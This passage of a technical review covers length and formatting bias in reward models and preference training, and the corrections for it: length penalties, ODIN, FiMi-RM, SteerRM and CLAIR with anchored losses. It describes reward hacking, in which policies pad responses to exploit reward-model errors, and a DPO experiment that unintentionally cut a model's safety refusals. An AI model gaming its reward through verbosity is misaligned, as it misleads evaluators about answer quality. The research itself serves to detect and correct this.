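$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is a target length (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD). A response of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1, and one of half that length scores 0.5. As a further comparison without training, the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each method with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset.

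| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The simulated annotators may favour length, but this cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight responses won less often than the response from the policy trained on the formula, even though it was longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty matters because it discourages repetitive filler, so the policy may have to reach the target length by adding more description.

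If they are right, a reward for length can improve content indirectly. A developer who sees a win rate of 58% can't infer that the reward model recognizes good answers, because a formula based only on length achieves almost the same rate.

### Why balancing worked on Stack and not on RLCD

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop responses from getting longer by changing PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, excluded long outputs from the updates, subtracted a penalty for length and rescaled the reward. In every run that trained successfully, responses still became longer than at the start, and the learned reward ended lower than under ordinary PPO. With the length penalty, training failed on WebGPT and Stack.

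They then changed the data for the reward model in three ways:

- Length balancing removes pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response wins as often as it loses.
- Random pairing adds pairs in which a response that originally lost now wins against a response to some other prompt.
- Truncation keeps roughly half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had been least confident.

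The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

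On Stack, balancing removed the correlation, and the reward model still predicted votes better than chance. A policy trained on its scores wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Responses grew from 59 to 82 tokens, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance.

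Balancing ensures that the length difference alone does not predict the label, but it does not control for other attributes that correlate with length. In the log-linear model described earlier, equal average lengths produce a score uncorrelated with length across the training pairs, and the results on Stack and WebGPT are close to this.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack may contain other easily learned features that a reward model can use when length no longer predicts which response was chosen. They also tracked individual pairs through training and found that reward models' confidence stayed low on most of them. The longer response was usually the chosen one in pairs that a model ranked correctly with high confidence, and usually the rejected one in pairs that it ranked incorrectly with high confidence. A small set of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore influence the whole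 model.

The way RLCD was made suggests another explanation. An instruction to be unhelpful changes many things about a response at once, such as how specific it is and whether it engages with the request. A reward model can learn these signs of helpfulness from length-balanced pairs. More specific responses will usually be longer among ordinary responses from a single model, so reward would still correlate with length even if length itself did not affect the reward. The published correlations fit both explanations. Rescoring RLCD responses after rewriting them to different lengths, as in the one-attribute tests, would help decide between them.

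### How length grows under DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO makes responses longer, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit and trains only on existing responses. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a collection of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained policies wrote responses about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data. Responses were longer when $\beta$ was smaller, which let the policy move further from the reference model.

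Most of this growth came early. On the HH dialogues with $\beta = 0.1$, responses almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, responses kept getting longer, but the win rate did not improve. In the two-feature example from the mathematics section, further training removed the early weight on length, but that did not happen in this run.

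Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The score had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on responses that the policy wrote itself. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in the score outside the training data, as happens with ordinary reward models.

Part of that correlation, however, arises because the implicit score adds up one term per token. On text sampled from the policy, each term is positive on average, because the policy tends to assign that text a higher probability than the reference model does. If the average term is 0.05 before multiplying by $\beta$, a 100-token response totals 5 and a 200-token response totals 10. This would happen even in a policy with no bias toward long responses, which may be why the correlation also appeared in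 the models that Park and colleagues had corrected. The doubling of response length is more direct evidence of the problem.

### A charge for each token

Their correction changes the goal of training. Annotators still choose according to a score $r$, but the policy has to maximize that score minus a charge of $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

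The best policy has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with the reduced score in place of $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels when we subtract one response's score from the other's. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the DPO loss with one extra term in the margin:

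$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)\right)\right]$$

The term is positive when the chosen response is longer. The loss is lower when the margin is larger, and the term already supplies part of the margin, so the policy learns less from that pair.

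If the chosen response has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 100, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra term is $0.01\times 50 = 0.5$. Both logarithms are zero at the start of training, so ordinary DPO has a margin of 0 and a gradient factor of 0.5, while the corrected version has a margin of 0.5 and a factor of 0.38. If the annotator had chosen the shorter response instead, the corrected margin would be −0.5 and the factor 0.62. The corrected gradient factor is therefore about 1.65 times as large when the shorter response wins as when the longer one does.

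The correction also changes the policy that training produces. Suppose the annotators' scores for the two responses differ by 0.8, so they choose the longer one 69% of the time. Ordinary DPO fits this rate when the two log-ratios differ by 8, because $0.1\times 8 = 0.8$. The policy's odds of writing the longer response rather than the shorter one are then $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the reference model's. With the correction, a difference of 3 is enough, because $0.1\times 3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, and the odds rise by a factor of about 20.

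The corrected policies wrote responses only slightly longer than the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, the correction raised the win rate a little on HH and lowered it a little on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, so keeping the same win rate with much shorter ones probably means the policy improved in other ways.

The gains are larger when responses are equally long. Corrected policies with a small $\beta$ produced responses about as long as those from ordinary DPO policies with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. On HH, the corrected policy also kept improving for both epochs instead of peaking early.

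*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates a response's likelihood, to separate a preference for verbosity from the other preferences in the data. It reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter than those of existing methods.

### A separate output for length

Other corrections act on the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give it two outputs, or heads, which share everything but the final layer. During training, the score of a response is the sum of a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to this sum, and a second loss pushes length into one of the heads:

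$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The loss is lowest when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with it. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different parts of the shared representation. Chen and colleagues then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

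Both reward models were versions of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, fine-tuned on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset written and rated by volunteers. The quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with response length, and accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near 70%. The quality head's choices changed less than that correlation suggests. Its accuracy was 82.4% on pairs in which the chosen response was longer, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary reward model, and 45.4% on pairs in which the rejected response was longer, compared with 39.3%. Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and the quality head about 73%, so by this measure the quality head still favoured length more than the annotators did.

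A correlation near zero is compatible with this because the loss compares responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while two responses to another have 200 and 300 tokens and score 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the longer response to each prompt scores one point higher. Policy training depends mainly on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

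The quality head nevertheless produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average response length. At any average length from 210 tokens up, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies above policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model was used with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight students also compared responses from policies matched for length and preferred ODIN's. Their guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, so they may have penalized padding more than ordinary users would.

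### Curves and length groups

Correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to fit a curve that predicts the model's score from response length alone. Next, they continue training the reward model on the preference pairs while penalizing any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the curve is refitted as the reward model changes.

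The score rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly for longer responses. So a constant penalty per token would be too small for the shortest responses, too large for the longest, or both.

The experiments compared FiMi-RM with a length penalty and with ODIN on HH data. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs, and the approximate values in the third column below are derived from that figure. For the last two columns, each reward model relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO, and GPT-4 compared the policy trained on those pairs with its starting model. The win rate uses AlpacaEval's length correction.

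| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Accuracy, chosen longer / rejected longer | Picks the longer response | Corrected win rate after DPO | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% / 56.9% | 65% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% / 59.0% | 63% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% / 59.5% | 63% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% / 65.7% | 57% | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM picked the longer response about as often as the annotators had, and its overall accuracy stayed within half a point of the ordinary reward model's. With Gemma2-9B as the base model, the corrected win rate rose less, from 57.4% to 59.5%, and responses shortened from 267 tokens to 189. A reward model that matches the annotators' rate may still be biased, because the annotators may have favored longer responses too.

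Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward model counterfactually invariant to length if a response would receive the same score had it been longer or shorter, with everything that length does not affect unchanged. Testing this directly would require, for example, a 50-token version of a 100-token response, which they consider very hard to write. They therefore enforce statistical independence between score and length, which follows from invariance under their causal assumptions.

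To do so, they sort responses into groups by length and add a penalty for every difference between the groups' scores:

$$\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in group $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, so it also detects curves and differences in spread that a correlation would miss. Independence is weaker than invariance, though. A reward model could satisfy it by overrating padding and underrating useful detail by the same amount.

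The condition can also be too strict. Suppose annotators choose 60% of long responses and 40% of short ones purely for their content, and a good reward model gives chosen responses 1 and rejected ones −1. Long responses then average 0.2 and short ones −0.2, and the penalty would push the two averages together. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones, so it would not change the scores in this example. They report that causal regularization reduced length bias, sycophancy, reliance on irrelevant concepts and discrimination between demographic groups.

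### Editing the reward model's internal features

All the corrections so far require training. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead edit a trained reward model's internal activity each time it scores a response. They use sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to discover attributes, to break this activity into features that can be switched off individually. To find the formatting features, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown and copy each one as plain text. They then picked the ten features that differed most strongly and most consistently between the two versions. During scoring, they set these features to zero and rebuild the internal activity from the rest. Most of the leading candidate features were in the first few layers, where a network registers surface details such as the asterisks around bold text.

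Sun and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench. The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's Hard comparisons and the plainer style in its Easy ones. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.0. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to about 30. Length could explain much of the remaining gap, since the elaborate responses in RM-Bench are also longer and more detailed.

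A simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the activity in each layer, did far more damage. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, it raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but cut Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%, so the reward model now penalized elaborate style about as heavily as it had rewarded it before. The sparse features can also reduce accuracy when transferred to another model. Applying the ten features found in the Skywork model to a reward model called Tulu lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

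The method also removed the effect of polite phrases added to rejected responses. Sun and colleagues mention verbosity as a possible extension but did not test it. The effect of length may be harder to remove than that of bold text, because no particular symbol marks a long response.

### Supervised tuning, DPO and KTO

Developers can also choose a different training method. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen responses, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on ordinary questions. The patterns involved words, dates and types of answer, so the study provides only indirect evidence about length.

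The table gives the average accuracy of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
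| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a document: the chosen response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: responses use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

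With the pattern in only 10% of the data, supervised tuning was already better than the other two methods at questions about documents and worse at mathematics, so those gaps are weak evidence about the effect of spurious patterns. The change in each method's scores as the pattern went from 10% to 90% of the data is more informative. On the document questions, supervised tuning lost 35.7 points when nearly every example taught it to say "no answer", and fell behind both other methods. DPO lost at most about 3 points on any task in the table.

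This does not establish that DPO resists spurious patterns. Supervised tuning made three passes through the data at nearly seven times DPO's learning rate, while DPO made only one pass. The DPO models may therefore have changed less, and the results do not include the untrained models needed to measure how much. Accuracy is also an incomplete test, because a model that has learned to put a date into every answer can still answer correctly, just as a model can become wordier without making more mistakes.

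### Unnamed attributes and useful length

Nearly all of these corrections require a developer to already suspect that length or formatting is a problem. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Chen and colleagues argue that some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary, because a model can't separate the sources of a reward without supervision or assumptions about the model and the data. Wang and colleagues present causal regularization as a remedy for a broad range of biases, but a developer still has to name each attribute and sort the responses by it. SteerRM also requires the developer to name each attribute, and it needs new example pairs for each one.

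The random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried is an exception. It doesn't use length, yet it lowered the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's responses averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO, and were about as good. On Stack, responses were better but no shorter, and on RLCD they were longer and worse.

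The other objection is that a correction may remove length that readers want. In the worked DPO pair, the annotators' scores differed by 0.8, and the correction removed 0.5 of that. If the 0.5 came from the annotators' taste for long responses, the policy learns exactly the right preference. If they cared only about the facts in the extra 50 tokens, the policy loses more than half of a preference it should have learned. The labels and the loss function are the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length, noting that thorough explanations often rate higher than brief ones and that users sometimes ask for detail.

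The best evidence in these papers that shorter responses kept most of their useful content comes from judgments that weren't corrected for length. In the Qwen experiment, FiMi-RM cut the average DPO response from 254 tokens to 174, while the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 is known to prefer longer responses, so it should have marked the shorter ones down if they had lost much that was useful. Chen and colleagues add that ODIN's policies kept their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, although those benchmarks don't measure whether a long explanation has lost a helpful step.

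Both replies concern averages over many prompts, and the policies of Zhao and colleagues wrote fewer than 300 tokens on average. A correction could still harm the minority of requests that need a long answer, such as a tutorial or a detailed comparison. One option is to make the correction depend on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite a method called ALBM, in which a separate component analyses the prompt and adjusts the weight of length. Another option is to train on counterfactual pairs that vary length and content separately, so that the data contain the distinction between the two, which a fixed length penalty has to assume.

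## Training on minimally edited pairs

Length corrections work on existing pairs. Developers can also build new pairs whose responses differ in fewer ways, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the label. In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues revise one response to obtain the other, which makes the pair similar to one of Winston's near misses.

### How CLAIR makes a pair

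The model to be trained answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then revises that answer, and the revision becomes the chosen response. Developers prompt the stronger model to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer", reasoning about what to change before it writes the revision and copying every part that needs no correction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the student and GPT-4 Turbo as the teacher. They started with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and dropped revisions that broke the output format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs.

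They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison:

- On-policy judging: Llama writes two responses and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
- Off-policy judging: both responses and the label come from UltraFeedback. Models weaker than Llama wrote about 80% of the chosen responses.
- Stronger Preferred: Llama writes the rejected response, as in CLAIR, but GPT-4 Turbo answers the prompt afresh instead of revising. Its answer counts as chosen without any judging.

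Stronger Preferred is the most informative comparison with CLAIR because GPT-4 Turbo produces every chosen response in both. A difference in results should therefore come from revising rather than from the quality of the teacher.

The two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43.11% of their combined vocabulary on average, compared with 39.06% for on-policy judging and 24.35% for Stronger Preferred. Turning one response into the other took an average of 1,108 single-character edits in CLAIR, 1,258 in on-policy judging and 1,607 in Stronger Preferred. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR as ahead "by a wide margin", which is true compared with Stronger Preferred but hardly compared with on-policy judging. CLAIR's revisions are also minimal only relative to the other methods, since more than half of the combined vocabulary appears in just one of the two responses and the edits still number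 more than 1,000.

This is partly due to the instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was told to make each answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", so adding a remark about Parisian food in the restaurant example was a reasonable way to make the answer more engaging. The label on that pair rewards both the corrected count and the remark. A developer who wanted to teach only accuracy could ask only for corrections.

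Revising also introduces a difference that on-policy judging avoids. Every chosen response in CLAIR contains some of GPT-4 Turbo's wording and no rejected response does, so a model could learn to prefer that wording. RATE's second rewrite controls for this kind of difference, but the CLAIR experiments have no equivalent control, such as pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo edited both responses.

People can also revise the responses. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Meta used human revisions when it developed Llama 3.1, but apparently to widen the quality gap between the responses in a pair rather than to isolate one difference.

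### Losses anchored to the starting model

The effect of CLAIR pairs depended heavily on the loss function. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested several, including two of their own, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO).

Write $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, that is, $\beta$ times the change in each response's log-probability since the start of training. DPO's loss depends only on $r_c - r_r$, so it allows both scores to fall. The two APO losses also take account of where each score lies:

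$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than it was at the start of training and the rejected response becomes less likely. The APO-down loss falls when both responses become less likely and the rejected one drops further. The margin is 3 in both rows of the next table.

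| Chosen score | Rejected score | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.07 |
| −2 | −5 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.83 |

DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' likelihoods whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. APO-zero favours making it more likely, and APO-down favours making it less likely. The better choice depends on the data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a model whose responses usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs that deserve 8 and 6. Making the chosen responses more likely would make the model's responses worse, so APO-down fits better. In CLAIR, the chosen response improves on what the model wrote, so APO-zero fits.

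### Results by training objective

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The researchers used two versions with different questions, from June and August 2024, on which Llama initially scored 41.45% and 40.5%. They trained for 18 epochs, saved the model after each one and reported the largest gain. The table gives that gain in percentage points, first for June and then for August. The last column shows the gain from supervised tuning on the chosen responses.

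| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
| On-policy judging | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| Off-policy judging | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

CLAIR with APO-zero produced the largest gain on both the June and August versions, and in June it closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. Stronger Preferred with the same loss made the model worse, by 1.70 points in June and 4.85 in August. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers raised accuracy by 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the harm came from contrasting those answers with Llama's. This supports the view that uncontrolled differences within a pair mislead training.

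The advantage over on-policy judging is less certain. With DPO, CLAIR's best gain was 0.55 points on the June version and 5.05 on the August version, compared with 4.00 and 5.20 for on-policy judging. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test questions also inflates every figure in the table. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, compared with 1.60 and 3.06 for on-policy judging with its best loss in the main comparison. A variant of APO-zero for unpaired responses raised the August average for on-policy judging to 3.92. CLAIR's average lead is therefore about 0.5 to 1.5 points, rather than the three points that the June maxima suggest.

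The change in accuracy also varied by topic. On the trivia questions, which make up 267 of the 988, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, accounting for more than half of the net gain. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Llama seems unlikely to have learned so many new facts from 29,000 revised answers, so part of the improvement may come from how it presents facts it had already learned.

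On-policy judging did best on length-controlled AlpacaEval. It gained 4.98 points with DPO, compared with 2.65 for CLAIR, and 5.51 with APO-zero, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR. Its best result was a gain of 7.63 points with APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers and it was cheap enough to run on every checkpoint.

Responses also became longer, although the researchers had excluded revisions that changed the length too much. They grew by 520 characters with CLAIR and 484 with on-policy judging after APO-zero, and by 966 and 341 after DPO. The difference within each pair can't fully explain the growth, because the same CLAIR pairs produced almost twice as much under DPO as under APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

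### Why both probabilities can fall

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the scores of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Under DPO, the scores of both responses first rose to high values, as under APO-zero, and then dropped to low ones, as under APO-down. APO-down did badly on CLAIR pairs, so the drop plausibly explains DPO's weak result on them in June.

A single training step shows how this happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each response more likely. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_c - g_r$, so for a small step

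$$\Delta \log\pi(y_c) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta \log\pi(y_r) \propto g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

The change in each response's log-probability also depends on the other response's gradient, an effect that *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls gradient entanglement. Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's has length 1.2. If the two responses are fairly different and the cosine between their gradients is 0.5, the product $g_c\cdot g_r$ is 0.6. The chosen response then gains 0.40 and the rejected one loses 0.84. If the responses are nearly identical and the cosine is 0.95, the product is 1.14, so the chosen response loses 0.14 and the rejected one loses 0.30. The loss still falls because the gap between them widens.

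If the gradient lengths were swapped, both responses would become more likely. Similarity therefore makes the two probabilities move together, and the longer gradient determines the direction. Text that a model assigns low probability tends to produce a longer gradient. In a CLAIR pair, the model wrote the rejected response, so it should assign the revision a lower probability, at least until training has made the revision more likely. This would fit the rise and later fall under DPO, though the CLAIR experiments did not measure gradients.

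Shared words that come after the edit are part of the problem. In the corrected egg pair, "Boil the egg for 10 minutes" is preferred to "Boil the egg for 4 minutes". The words before the number have the same context in both responses, so their contributions to the margin cancel exactly. At the number, DPO raises the probability of "10" and lowers that of "4", as intended. But it also raises the probability of "minutes" after "10" and lowers it after "4". The model represents these two contexts almost identically, so it can hardly do both.

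If the model assigns "minutes" a probability of 95% after "10" and 90% after "4", the upward push on the output weights for that word is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.10. The net push makes "minutes" less likely after either number. In a long response with one early correction, these opposing pushes can recur at every later word.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the same conflict for the special tokens that mark the structure and end of a response. The chosen and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so the model "needs to increase and reduce the likelihood of these tokens simultaneously". Meta left them out of the DPO loss, which stabilized training.

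### Preferring "No" to "Never"

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this loss "likelihood displacement" and investigate where the probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they trained on a single prompt with a single pair. The prompt was a statement, and the model replied with one token to say whether it agreed.

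Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

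Each token has a vector in the model's output layer, and a token's score is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. Razin and colleagues show that training on a minimally edited pair shifts the state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. In an invented example with one dimension, representing agreement, "Yes" is at 1, "No" (chosen) is at −1 and "Never" (rejected) is at −1.5. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $-1-(-1.5)=0.5$, so the state moves 0.5 towards agreement. The score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, that of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" falls by 0.75. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the outcome depends on how they are arranged.

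For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of those states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_c\cdot S_r - \|S_c\|^2$$

The theory predicts that a higher CHES score leads to a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by how much the chosen responses' probability fell.

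Pal and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper that a small edit distance between the responses causes displacement, but Razin and colleagues later found that edit distance did not predict which groups were affected. This is only a little reassurance for anyone who trains on edited pairs, because different models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and even its most similar pairs may have less in common than two sentences that differ in one number.

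The score also depends on length. Two identical responses score 0, and unrelated ones score about $-\|S_c\|^2$. If the rejected response is similar to the chosen one but twice as long, so that $S_r = 2S_c$, the score is $+\|S_c\|^2$. In real data, Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Removing these pairs would therefore remove many of the cases that counteract length bias, in which the shorter response won. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalized version of the score to filter data.

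Displacement sharply reduced refusals in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant to encourage refusals.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

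APO-zero is one of several losses that counteract the fall. Pal and colleagues proposed another, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to DPO. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains, the penalty applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the notation used above, the margin becomes

$$r_c - r_r - \lambda\max(0, -r_c)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 5$, scores of 2 and −1 still give a margin of 3, while scores of −2 and −5 give −7, so the loss is now very high in the second case. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), from developers who used the method on more than 72,000 pairs, states that it does better than DPO especially when the two responses differ by only a few edits. *Rethinking DPO* is more critical and argues that the penalty becomes substantial only once the probability of the chosen response is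 close to zero.

A simpler remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response to the loss. Meta gave this term a weight of 0.2 when training Llama 3. In machine translation, translators' corrections of machine output are a natural source of edited pairs. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) describes a loss for such pairs that combines the same term with a version of DPO that has no reference model.

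Razin and colleagues prefer to change the data. In their safety experiment, the added term kept refusals from falling, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores raised refusals further. They conclude that developers should choose pairs with "sufficiently distinct preferences".

This recommendation and the advice to make pairs as similar as possible address different problems. Similar responses make it clearer which attribute the label rewards, while distinct ones make it easier for DPO to raise the chosen response's probability. A loss such as APO-zero removes some of the need for distinct responses because it directly rewards that increase, but the gradients still overlap. The model also learns little from a pair of refusals if the only difference is that one is worded slightly better, even when nothing else goes wrong.

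### Learning from unedited pairs

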